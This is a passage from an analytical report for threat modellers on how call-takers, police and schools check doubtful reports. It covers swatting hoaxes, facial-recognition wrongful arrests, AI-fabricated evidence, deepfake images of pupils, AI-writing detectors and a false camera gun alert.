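Officers given correct information made errors at less than a quarter of the control group's rate. A call-taker who learns that a report is doubtful can therefore protect people by radioing that doubt to officers already on their way. If the reassurance is wrong, though, it may delay officers who face a real gun. Every officer who saw the handgun fired, but Taylor had the impression that those expecting a phone fired much later, according to Police1.

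Taylor designed the scene to be ambiguous, so the 62% does not estimate the chance that police will shoot the victim of a hoax. Officers had to decide at once about a man who thrust an object towards them, whereas in the street they might have taken cover or kept their distance. The man was also white, so the experiment leaves out any effect of race on shooting decisions. Error rates vary widely between simulated scenes. In *Police lethal force errors and stress physiology* (2023), 187 Canadian officers taking their annual assessment made the wrong decision in 7.55% of video scenes that did not call for shooting, but never in the one live, acted scene of that kind. The live scene had a different story from the video ones, so the format may not explain the whole gap. A virtual reality trial with 77 volunteers, about half of them in law enforcement, found no significant effect of advance information.

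Evidence from real calls is consistent with Taylor's result, though it concerns how officers judge a scene, not whether they shoot. Gillooly's *Lights and Sirens* (2022) studied 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a dispatch centre in southeast Michigan. Truly dangerous calls get a high priority from call-takers and officers alike, so simply comparing high-priority calls with others would have been misleading. But calls reached the centre's 31 call-takers almost at random, and some call-takers habitually rated the same kinds of call higher than others did. Gillooly could therefore isolate calls that got a high priority because of who answered.

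Officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a call high priority if the call-taker had done so. The effect was strongest for mental health calls. Part of the 42-point difference may come from officers who left the call-taker's rating unchanged to save time, since the data don't distinguish them from officers who saw danger. The Council on Criminal Justice notes in its summary that more research is needed on whether these ratings lead to more force.

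A threat model that lists "call-taker questions the caller" and "officers assess the scene" as two safeguards therefore counts some of the same judgement twice. Because the checks are dependent, multiplying their error rates as if they were independent would understate the risk. Officers do usually discover that nobody has been shot, but they are less likely to arrive with an open mind, and the people inside are in the most danger in the first moments.

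### Hoax calls in 2025 and 2026

The Public Safety Threat Alliance and APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, surveyed the field between December 2025 and January 2026. Of 766 respondents, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting call in the previous year, and 68 of those had dealt with more than ten. Adding up the lowest number in each answer band gives at least 1,821 hoaxes. The total is rough because people with experience of hoaxes were probably keener to respond, colleagues may have counted the same call, and 60 respondents could not track the number. There is no mandatory national system for logging these calls, and 277 respondents said no central body tracked theirs.

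The survey also recorded 262 reports of AI-generated voices. Call-takers identified them by ear, so the count leaves out any voice good enough to pass as human and may include real people who sounded odd. Police have the same trouble with fraud. A Kansas City police spokesman told Axios that scam victims rarely know whether the voice was real. Synthetic voices have been used in swatting before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* covers Torswats, a seller of hoax calls who used such voices to target schools, homes and businesses. Some of those calls led to lockdowns or armed responses.

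Universities generally warned people first and checked afterwards. At Villanova University in August 2025, a false alert about an active shooter interrupted a mass for new students, and police were on campus within minutes (Tuquero, 2025, *Villanova University was targeted by ‘swatting’*).

Three incidents in Wisconsin within three weeks in 2026 show how hard it is for call-takers to tell false reports from sincere ones. On 26 August a woman in Hartland told 911 that someone was holding her at gunpoint, and a school locked down. Police said it was untrue and arrested her the same day (Beversdorf 2026, *Hartland swatting call, police response; 50-year-old woman arrested*). On 2 September the University of Wisconsin-Whitewater sent out an alert headed "Active Threat to Life" and withdrew it shortly afterwards. Officials said somebody had walked into a building, yelling, with what people believed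 was a weapon (Schumacher 2026, *University of Wisconsin-Whitewater ‘Active Threat to Life’ Alert*). That report was mistaken but sincere. On 14 September a man falsely told police in Oshkosh that he had shot his girlfriend (WVBO 2026, *Hoax shooting call near UW-Oshkosh sparks police investigation*). If police had learned from Hartland to doubt such calls, they would have doubted honest witnesses in Whitewater.

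Some institutions responded more lightly. In September 2026, an Idaho high school went into a "hall check", apparently a milder step than a lockdown, while deputies investigated a threat, according to KSL's *Idaho high school is victim of alleged 'swatting' hoax, deputies say*. The University of Washington police describe several offices working together to quickly establish that a threat was not real.

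The worst known harm was in 2017, when a police officer in Kansas shot and killed a man while responding to a hoax call, according to Fox News. Without a national log, there is no reliable count of people hurt since then.

Prosecution depends on finding the caller, which was easy in Hartland. According to *Recent String of Swatting Calls Creates 'a Severe Threat to Public Safety'* (2026), police in Warren, Michigan, were still trying to identify the people behind a run of hoaxes in March 2026; if caught, those people would face felony charges and have to pay restitution. Modellers should be wary of assuming that such penalties do much to deter callers who expect to stay anonymous.

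Protocols for spotting hoaxes exist, but there appears to be no published test of whether they work. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends written procedures, training and agreed contacts at places such as schools, and says many centres have no written procedure for swatting. Trained call-takers reported more confidence, but the survey did not measure whether they identified more hoaxes. A proper test would also have to count the genuine calls a protocol delayed. Gillooly points to medical dispatch, where call-takers following a script correctly coded 98.5% of calls about obvious or expected deaths. That is encouraging, but those callers were not trying to deceive anyone.

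### What to enter in the threat model

A check is useful only if its result reaches officers before they first make contact with someone at the address, usually within minutes of the call. The chance of that is the product of several probabilities, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose an emergency centre has a contact it can ring for half of the places that hoaxers name. Staff ring the contact in 60% of those cases, and the answer reaches officers in time in 70% of the cases where they ring. The check then works in 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of hoaxes, even though the centre has a verification procedure.

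| Entry | School or campus | Private home |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Minutes, with staff on site who can look | Minutes, often with nobody independent to ask |
| Chance of a check before force is used | Unknown; higher if the centre has a contact and staff use it | Unknown; close to zero unless the centre has evidence otherwise |
| Harm when it fails | Lockdown, panic, officers unavailable elsewhere, a small chance of a shooting | Armed officers confronting a resident, a small chance of a death |

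A threat model should estimate disruption and death separately, because almost every successful hoax causes disruption but rarely a death, and a single average would hide the deaths. Taylor's experiment is a good reason to test a higher probability of a shooting when officers expect a gun, but it is less suitable as a source for the probability itself.

Call-takers have to treat a report as real until they can show that it isn't, so a more convincing voice adds little to the chance that officers will go. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, cheap synthetic voices would therefore matter more through *a*, the number of attempts, than through *p*, the chance that each succeeds.

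The quality of a faked voice matters more when the voice deceives the person who then calls the police. In July 2026 a resident of Boone County, Missouri, heard an AI imitation of their daughter's voice say that kidnappers had her at gunpoint, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*. A call-taker who questioned that parent would have heard a sincere and frightened person. Police settled the matter by finding the daughter, who was safe and knew nothing about the call.

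## Police investigations: how the rule of corroboration works in practice

Detectives usually have more time than emergency call-takers. Before arresting anyone, they can find out where a suspect was, ask for phone records and compare witnesses' accounts. Many police forces require such checks when a suspect's name comes from facial recognition software. Journalists and inspectors have looked into whether detectives carry them out, and their findings are the best available evidence on how corroboration works in practice. The findings also suggest what detectives may do with other doubtful leads, including messages and recordings fabricated with AI.

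### A match is a lead

In a retrospective search, police take a still from a security camera or a phone and compare it with stored photographs, mainly of people they have arrested. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to the parliamentary research office POST. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes three steps.

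1. The software compares the image with the database and lists similar faces.
2. A specially trained operator compares those faces with the image by eye and confirms or rejects each possible match.
3. An investigating officer reviews a confirmed match and weighs it with the other evidence, as in any investigation.

The Home Office calls a match "only ever one piece of intelligence". Police use intelligence to decide where to look, and evidence to help prove a case in court. American departments have similar rules. In St Louis, for example, officers may not use a match as the sole basis for any decision.

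Police need the rule because a lookalike can come top of the list when the culprit's photograph is not in the database. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that the national system returned the right person in 99% of searches where that person was in the database, but a detective rarely knows whether the culprit is there. Suppose police run 100 searches and the culprit is in the database in 60 of them. The software lists the culprit in about 59 of those. If operators confirm all 59, and also a lookalike in 10 of the other 40 searches, about one in seven confirmed matches is wrong.

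The operator and the investigating officer both check the result, but they are judging the same resemblance that led the software to list the face. Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a facial recognition search flagged him, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force later wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It ruled out racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves. Their assessment could have caught an obvious mismatch, but it was a weak safeguard against a close lookalike.

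Training does not remove the problem. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the state of Michigan, picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photographs returned by the software as a match for a watch thief. She was wrong, and Detroit police arrested Williams partly on her finding. She later described in a deposition how well his lips and facial hair matched the thief's. Michigan State Police said it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads, but a detective may trust a match because an examiner has confirmed it, in which case each is relying on the other. A threat model should therefore count the software, the examiner and the officer's own look at the photographs as one check of resemblance. A separate check has to draw on other evidence, such as an alibi, a fingerprint or a phone's location.

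### How often detectives look further

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15, spread over 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those arrests broke the department's own policy. One officer wrote that an uncorroborated result was a "100% match".

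The reporters found that 15 of 23 departments, or 65%, had made at least one arrest without corroboration. This is a share of departments, not arrests, so a department that did this once counts the same as one that does it every week. The 65% also doesn't describe American police as a whole. We don't know what the other 52 departments did, so the share among all 75 could be anywhere from 20% to 89%.

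Some police and prosecutors do not think they are breaking a rule. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the Washington Post published its findings. Louis Kelly, the local prosecutor, said officers had to be free to "use common sense and available methods". Other departments said that an officer can tell whether two photographs show the same person. On that view, an officer who compares the photographs has met the requirement for corroboration.

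In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services published a review of retrospective facial recognition searches by British police. Police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

The inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others made too few enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Staff had also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. These findings appear in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary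 of the Guardian's coverage.

A modeller can't derive a rate from "some investigators", but the finding does help to explain why the rule fails. Training could help an officer who has never heard of the rule, but an officer who knows it and has forty other cases needs time. Forces seem to lack both time and skill. By September 2026 the inspectorate had assessed 13 forces on how well they investigate crime of any kind. It rated none of them good, seven as requiring improvement and two as inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS 'extremely disappointed' as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026).

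In 2025 the inspectorate also recommended that forces compare any images with the databases before closing an investigation (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025). This will solve some crimes, but it will also add searches in cases where detectives have run out of other leads and so have the least other evidence to check a match against.

### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

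The Washington Post reconstructed a case of this kind. In late 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Detective Matthew Shute studied the surveillance videos, visited homeless shelters and called Feldman repeatedly, without success. Months later he uploaded a still from a blurry video to a program that searches more than 250,000 local mug shots, although the program's manual asks for a high-quality image. The attacker in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several names, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four.

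Three separate things then went wrong.

Police had no corroboration. Shute later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent link to the platform and no history of violence. Gatlin owned a truck and rarely took public transport. When detectives delay an enquiry, it can become impossible to make. Gatlin thinks he was at home that day, but police did not come to him until eight months later, and by then he could not prove it.

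The corroboration police then obtained depended on the software's match. On 9 August 2021 officers took six photographs, including one of Gatlin, to Feldman's apartment building. They included Gatlin only because the software had put him on a list, so officers were asking Feldman, the witness, to confirm the software's choice. Feldman's answer was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint.

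The police also ignored evidence that pointed away from Gatlin. Body-camera footage shows Feldman putting Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and indicating another man, saying "I want to say it's him." The detectives did not immediately accept this, and Feldman brought Gatlin's picture back, unsure which of the two it was. Detective Matthew Welle encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin, and Welle said "Okay!" and had Feldman sign. When officers came to arrest Gatlin, they asked if he had a metro card. He said no, and they arrested him anyway.

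Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 cash bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. The footage came to light only when an officer mentioned it under questioning, although both sides already had a police report that referred to it. At a hearing in February 2024, Shute was asked whether the procedure was a reliable way to identify a suspect and answered, "I do not." The judge watched the video and barred the identification from court, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

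Each failure also occurs without the others. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had identified him correctly, but he was an ordinary customer who had cashed a genuine $1,500 cheque at the same branch that day. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, and nobody checked the time stamp. A correct match identifies the person in a picture but doesn't show that they did anything wrong. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though they had fingerprints and DNA from the scene that pointed to somebody else. A modeller who asks only whether police collected independent evidence would score Woodbridge as a success.

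### Why a line-up adds so little

A photo line-up is a reasonable test when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as possession of the stolen goods. If the witness picks that person, the police have learned something new. Facial recognition makes the test unreliable because it selects suspects who look like the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness error, told the Washington Post that the resemblance may be too close for many people to tell the two apart: "Of course they're going to pick him."

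The difference can be large. Suppose 20 of 100 suspects are guilty and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent one 10% of the time, they will pick 12 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, so 60% of the suspects they pick are guilty. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes whom witnesses pick half the time, witnesses will pick the same 12 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, so only 23% of the suspects they pick are guilty, barely above the 20% that police started with. These rates are invented, but the reasoning holds for any numbers. A witness who remembers the culprit's face well may even do more damage than Feldman, since the lookalike fits a good memory.

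Police have used even weaker forms of confirmation. In the lawsuit over Williams's arrest, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Detroit detectives took no statements from people who had been in the shop, and instead showed a line-up to a security consultant for the company. In Maryland, police pressed a probation officer who knew Alonzo Sawyer to confirm him as the man who had assaulted a bus driver. The officer did so, then retracted his statement after Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront him.

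A lawsuit filed in June 2026 describes the same sequence. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, they obtained the warrant with only a match from grainy photographs and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up. The ACLU of Florida alleges that they also withheld information from the warrant application showing that Dillon could not have done it. These are his lawyers' claims, and the officers may dispute them.

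Police can also leave the match out of the paperwork. A Louisiana detective who wanted a warrant for Randal Reid told the judge that the identification came from "a credible source", without mentioning software. A detective in Baton Rouge then used the identification to get a second warrant for a similar theft, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* recounts. Phone records later showed that Reid had been in Georgia. Anyone reading the file would have seen warrants from two police forces, though both rested on one search. A judge is one of the few people outside the investigation who could stop an arrest, but can't question a match that the application leaves out.

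### The police's reply

Police chiefs and the Home Office reply that the searches solve crimes and that existing safeguards protect the public. The evidence for the first claim is good. Police used facial recognition to identify 127 suspects after the disorder of August 2024 in the UK, and to find a man who admitted burgling 79 properties. South Wales Police took around 14 days to make an identification without the software and typically minutes with it, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). American investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and backed up the matches with phone locations and social media posts, so officers can follow the corroboration rule when they have the staff and the motivation.

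Solved cases are weak evidence for the claim about safeguards, because a correct match can lead to a confession whether or not detectives corroborated it first. The list of successes would look much the same if they skipped their enquiries half the time. We need to know how often police act on a wrong match, but the records are poor. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. But nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match, and a force can report only the errors it notices. The letter to Choudhury is a reason to doubt that the number of wrongful arrests is still zero.

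American figures have the same weakness. The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* has since counted at least 14. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that an earlier inquiry by the newspaper found authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Many people who could have complained would therefore not have known it was used.

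Inspectors could collect better data by drawing a random sample of confirmed matches and recording, for each one, what else linked the suspect to the crime before the arrest, whether that evidence was independent of the suspect's face, and how the case ended. About 400 files would be enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share of matches that detectives had corroborated. Measuring wrongful arrests would take a far larger sample, because they are presumably rare. If inspectors examined 3,000 searches that had returned a possible match and found no wrongful arrest, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At about 216,000 such searches a year (74% of 291,341), that would mean up to 216 wrongful arrests.

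Case outcomes would also need careful interpretation, because prosecutors drop cases against some guilty people and an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail. The larger obstacle is that the files may lack the necessary information. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that audits of police by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found gaps in records and training. FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner has asked the police there to collect better data on how effective facial recognition searches are. The Home Office is funding a national evaluation and promised an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

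### Evidence that somebody has fabricated

There appears to be no survey of how police handle AI-fabricated evidence comparable to the one on facial recognition. The best-documented case is still the Pikesville recording, in which detectives traced the sender and had experts examine the clip. But that case was a national scandal, and a detective has less reason to spend weeks on an ordinary complaint.

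Suppose a woman shows an officer threatening messages on her phone, apparently from her former husband, whom a court has ordered not to contact her. The officer could arrest him based on the messages alone. The officer could also ask her sister, who confirms that she saw the messages, but on the same phone. As with the tainted line-up, the second person is only vouching for the first piece of evidence. If the man then hands over his own phone and the messages aren't on it, the officer may assume that he deleted them. Records from the phone company or messaging service would be better evidence, because neither the woman nor her former husband controls them.

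A detective who is careful about mistaken matches could still be misled by fabricated evidence. Facial recognition software picks out strangers, so asking what connected the suspect to the victim would have helped Gatlin. But people who fabricate evidence usually target someone they know. The former husband does have a motive, a history with the complainant and a familiar phone number, and each of these will seem to confirm the messages. A fabricator can also supply more evidence when the police ask. For these reasons, a modeller should not assume that corroboration works as well against deliberate fabrication as it does against honest error.

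Police can't simply distrust screenshots, because most such messages are probably genuine and waiting weeks for records would leave many people in danger. An officer can keep the two people apart that night without treating the messages as proved. The threat model needs to include whether anyone requests the records afterwards, and whether the man is held in a cell while he waits for them.

Sometimes the person suspected of fabricating evidence is a police officer. In June 2026 Derbyshire Police in England was investigating an officer accused of using AI to "create evidence" in a "number of cases", according to V2 Radio's *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026). The force had taken the officer off frontline duties and had made no arrests. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, was contacting defence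 teams and courts that the alleged conduct might have affected. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* reports that the concerns came from inside the force and that investigators were examining whether manipulated digital content had entered several cases.

The allegations may be wrong, or may concern something less serious than fabricated evidence, but a threat model that lists police only as responders cannot represent them. An investigating officer who fabricates evidence is also the person whose job is to check it, so the corroboration rule offers no protection unless somebody else examines the original. That could be a supervisor, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and each needs to know how the officer obtained the material. Gatlin's lawyer learned of the software from a police report, but Reid's judge was told only of a credible source.

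## Schools: fabricated images, cheating accusations and automated alerts

Police, prosecutors and courts divide the work of investigating, charging and judging, so each can catch some of the others' mistakes. In a school, the head teacher often does all three jobs, alongside other duties and with little training in investigation. The accuser and the accused may also share a classroom or a bus before anyone has worked out what happened.

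### Sexual images of pupils made with AI

"Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude and take no skill to use. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a national survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group. In the survey, 12% of pupils in grades 9 to 12 and 8% of teachers had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in 2024–25. These figures count people who had heard of an image, not incidents.

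British figures look higher, but they don't separate AI fakes from other misuse of pupils' images. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reports that 49% of 500 UK headteachers surveyed had dealt with a pupil's image being misused, manipulated or used for blackmail. The survey's sponsor, Aidos, sells software that disguises pupils' faces in school photographs.

A typical school policy assumes that the victim tells an adult, the adult knows what to do, and the school then stops the image spreading and informs the police if the law requires it. There is some evidence on each step.

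Most victims seek help, but not necessarily from their school. Education Week (2025) reported a survey in which 16% of young people targeted by a deepfake nude sought no support, for reasons that included fear of not being believed. More than half of those who did seek support, or over 40% of all victims, went to a parent, teacher or other adult. When a pupil makes images of several classmates, the school will probably hear from at least one of them, but it is much more likely to miss a case with a single victim.

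The adult who hears the complaint often has little guidance. Only 21% of the teachers whom Laird and colleagues surveyed had received a policy on sexual deepfakes from their school or district, and about 10% had learned in training whom to tell. Some schools may have policies that their teachers have never seen, but these would not help a teacher respond to a pupil's complaint. Among pupils, 15% had learned how the school would punish someone who shared such an image, and 11% had learned whom to tell about one.

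How often schools involve the police is uncertain. Of teachers who knew of a pupil sharing a sexual deepfake, 24% said someone had reported the pupil to the police. Only 37 teachers answered, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

The law is unclear too. School staff in most American states must report suspected child sexual abuse, which includes using a child to produce sexual images. But a pupil can alter a classmate's photograph without the classmate taking part, and Pfefferkorn (2025) found in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this left staff unsure whether they had to report it. She and her Stanford colleagues interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025 and obtained documents from four school districts. They found that schools were sometimes slow to act on a tip, sometimes failed to tell the authorities in time, and could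 put discipline ahead of helping victims. Some interviewees suspected that schools wanted to keep the matter quiet.

The Stanford team interviewed six current or former law enforcement officers, two victims and only one teacher, and could not arrange interviews with school leaders. Their study is good evidence of how schools go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they do, and it leaves out the principals' side. News reports have the same bias. 404 Media describes one badly handled case, in which administrators did not report images of about seven pupils and put a staff member who was herself a victim in charge of the inquiry. The police heard about it from three parents.

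Schools have since begun to change their rules. Illinois now requires schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies (Banerji, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*). One Illinois principal has named an associate principal to act on reports. He and another principal said they would involve the police if they thought an investigation was warranted, which still leaves that decision to them. In November 2026 a newer Education Week survey found that many educators knew little about the risk of deepfakes (Banerji, *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*).

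### The expulsion in Louisiana

The best-documented failure happened at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, in August 2025. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reconstructed it for the Associated Press, partly from a recording of a girl's disciplinary hearing.

At about 7 a.m. on 26 August, the girl and two friends told the guidance counsellor that boys were sharing AI-made nude images of girls at the school. None of the three had seen the images. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, but the images were on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after someone views them. No pupil admitted anything, and when the principal, Danielle Coriell, checked again at 2 p.m., the school had still found no pictures. About 15 minutes later, the girl got on the school bus and saw the boy she suspected showing the images to a friend. She hit him,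 urged others to join in, and then punched and stomped on him.

The district expelled the girl and sent her to an alternative school. On the day of her hearing, three weeks after the fight, the sheriff's department charged a boy with ten counts of spreading AI-generated images. It charged a second boy in December and decided not to charge her. Investigators eventually found fake nudes of eight pupils and two adults. The school board let her return in November, after more than ten weeks, but upheld the expulsion, according to KPEL.

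The superintendent said that the district had followed all its protocols and that the public had heard a one-sided story. Privacy law prevents the district from saying whether it disciplined the boy, and the girl's lawyers allege that it did not. The girl attacked him, and a school has to respond to an attack. But the district could have followed its protocols and still failed, because the staff's main check could hardly have found what they were looking for.

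Suppose the principal thought at the start that there was an 80% chance the images existed. If they did, a search of public social media might find them one time in five, given that Snapchat deletes them. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the images exist is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.84 ≈ 76%

The search should barely have changed her mind. The deputy could have questioned the boys who had described the images, or sought a lawful way to examine the suspect's phone. Staff could also have kept the boy and the girl off the same bus without deciding who was telling the truth.

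Coriell explained her doubts at the hearing: "Kids lie a lot." Emergency call-takers deal mostly with honest callers and learn to believe what they hear, whereas a principal who settles quarrels all day can learn to doubt it. These habits, learned from ordinary cases, fail when a case is unusual. The fight was also much easier to act on than the images. A video of it was on Facebook, and the district and sheriff's office described a public demand that the school hold the fighters accountable. Staff had no such proof of the images, which may be why the first pupil they punished was a victim.

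The school's task was also much the same as it would have been with real images. A school has to stop a nude image of a 13-year-old from spreading whether or not it is real, so software that detects AI images would not have helped these girls. At Pikesville, by contrast, the district needed to know whether a recording was genuine.

A threat model should therefore record how many hours pass before somebody stops the sharing. At Sixth Ward, nobody stopped it within the school day. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, gives social media companies 48 hours to remove such images after a verified request, but a class can see them in an afternoon. Unless a school can show otherwise, a modeller should assume that its response reduces later harm, such as continued harassment, but does little to limit the first day's spread. The model should also record harm caused by the school. The girl spent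 more than ten weeks away from her own school, during which her father got her into therapy for depression and anxiety.

### Accusations of AI-written work

Here the school usually has the evidence in hand, but may not be able to tell what it means. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and assigns each word a probability *p*, given the words before it. For a text of *N* words,

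perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. AI-generated text tends to have low perplexity because the system that wrote it favours likely words. Many newer detectors are classifiers, programs trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Both kinds of detector produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff at which a text counts as suspicious.

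People who write plainly also score low on perplexity. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-generated, but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this for at most about three essays (0.61⁷ ≈ 3% of 91). A teacher who checked a flagged essay with a second detector would therefore often have got the same wrong result.

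Those error rates are out of date. Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found nearly perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that three commercial detectors did better than an open-source one. The best, Pangram, rarely flagged human writing or missed AI writing, even in short passages and text reworded by software to escape detection. It was the only detector that could keep false positives below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Using the 61% figure today would therefore overstate the danger of a good detector, and using Pangram's figure for any free website a teacher finds would understate the danger. Both studies also predate the latest AI systems, so their results need regular checking.

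If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest work and its errors fall at random, a pupil who hands in 30 honestly written pieces a year has a 14% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.995³⁰). In practice, errors probably cluster on pupils with a particular writing style, so most pupils will never be falsely flagged and a few will be flagged several times. Staff may well read those repeated flags as a pattern of cheating.

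Some people can detect AI writing by reading it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often used AI for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one. People who seldom used AI did much worse, so a teacher's ability to detect AI writing probably depends on how often the teacher uses AI. The articles were written by professionals or AI, which makes them easier to judge than a 14-year-old's homework, and schools don't have five experts read every essay.

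A detector can also correctly detect AI use when the pupil has done nothing wrong. More schools now permit some use of AI, and a pupil who used it in a permitted way may get the same score as one who let it write the essay. A school that treats the score as proof of cheating makes the same kind of mistake as the Miami police, who correctly identified a man at a bank but wrongly jailed him.

About four in ten teachers regularly used a detector in 2024–25, according to Laird and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how often teachers look for other evidence before making an accusation. A teacher at Hingham High School in Massachusetts did so after software flagged a pupil's history project in 2023. The document's editing history showed that the pupil had spent about 52 minutes in it, whereas most classmates had spent between seven and nine hours. The project also cited books that did not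 exist. When the pupil's parents sued, a federal court refused their request for an order against the school (*Harris v. Adams*, 2024). The editing history and the invented books would each have been worth investigating even if the detector had flagged nothing.

Appeals are hard to study because few schools publish results. In the CDT survey, roughly one teacher in seven knew of a pupil at their school who was accused of cheating with AI and whom the school later cleared or could not prove guilty. More than a third knew of a pupil who had lost credit for proven AI use. These are shares of teachers, so they don't show what proportion of accusations fail. The best figure comes from Australian Catholic University, which recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and dismissed around a quarter after investigation, according to an October 2025 report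 by Australia's ABC News. The university has since stopped using its AI detector. As with dropped prosecutions, a dismissed case doesn't prove innocence, so a quarter is not an estimate of the error rate.

For a threat model, the expected number of wrongly punished pupils is

honest pieces of work × false positive rate × (1 − share cleared by other evidence)

If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of 10,000 honest essays, it produces 50 false flags. If teachers look further in 60% of these cases, clear the pupil in nine out of ten of those, and punish the rest, they will clear 27 pupils and wrongly punish 23. With a detector that wrongly flags 5%, they would wrongly punish 230. The number of honest essays can come from the school's records, and the false positive rate from tests of the school's own detector at the cut-off it uses. The share of false flags that teachers clear is unknown, so a modeller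 should try a range of values from zero upwards.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Camera-alert software starts incidents without any complaint from a pupil. Baltimore County Public Schools, the district from the Pikesville case, pays the company Omnilert to scan video from about 7,000 school cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025 the system flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School.

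Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes a sensible rule. Trained safety staff review every alert and then either validate it, in which case they call the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts too, but only "for awareness purposes". The same document gives the timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
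| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. The principal did not know that the reviewers had cancelled the alert, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. The reviewers had correctly dismissed it within two minutes, and she acted on it 11 minutes later. The officers then received a report of an armed person, based on a picture that three people had already judged harmless. Taylor's simulator experiment suggests how much such a report can influence an officer.

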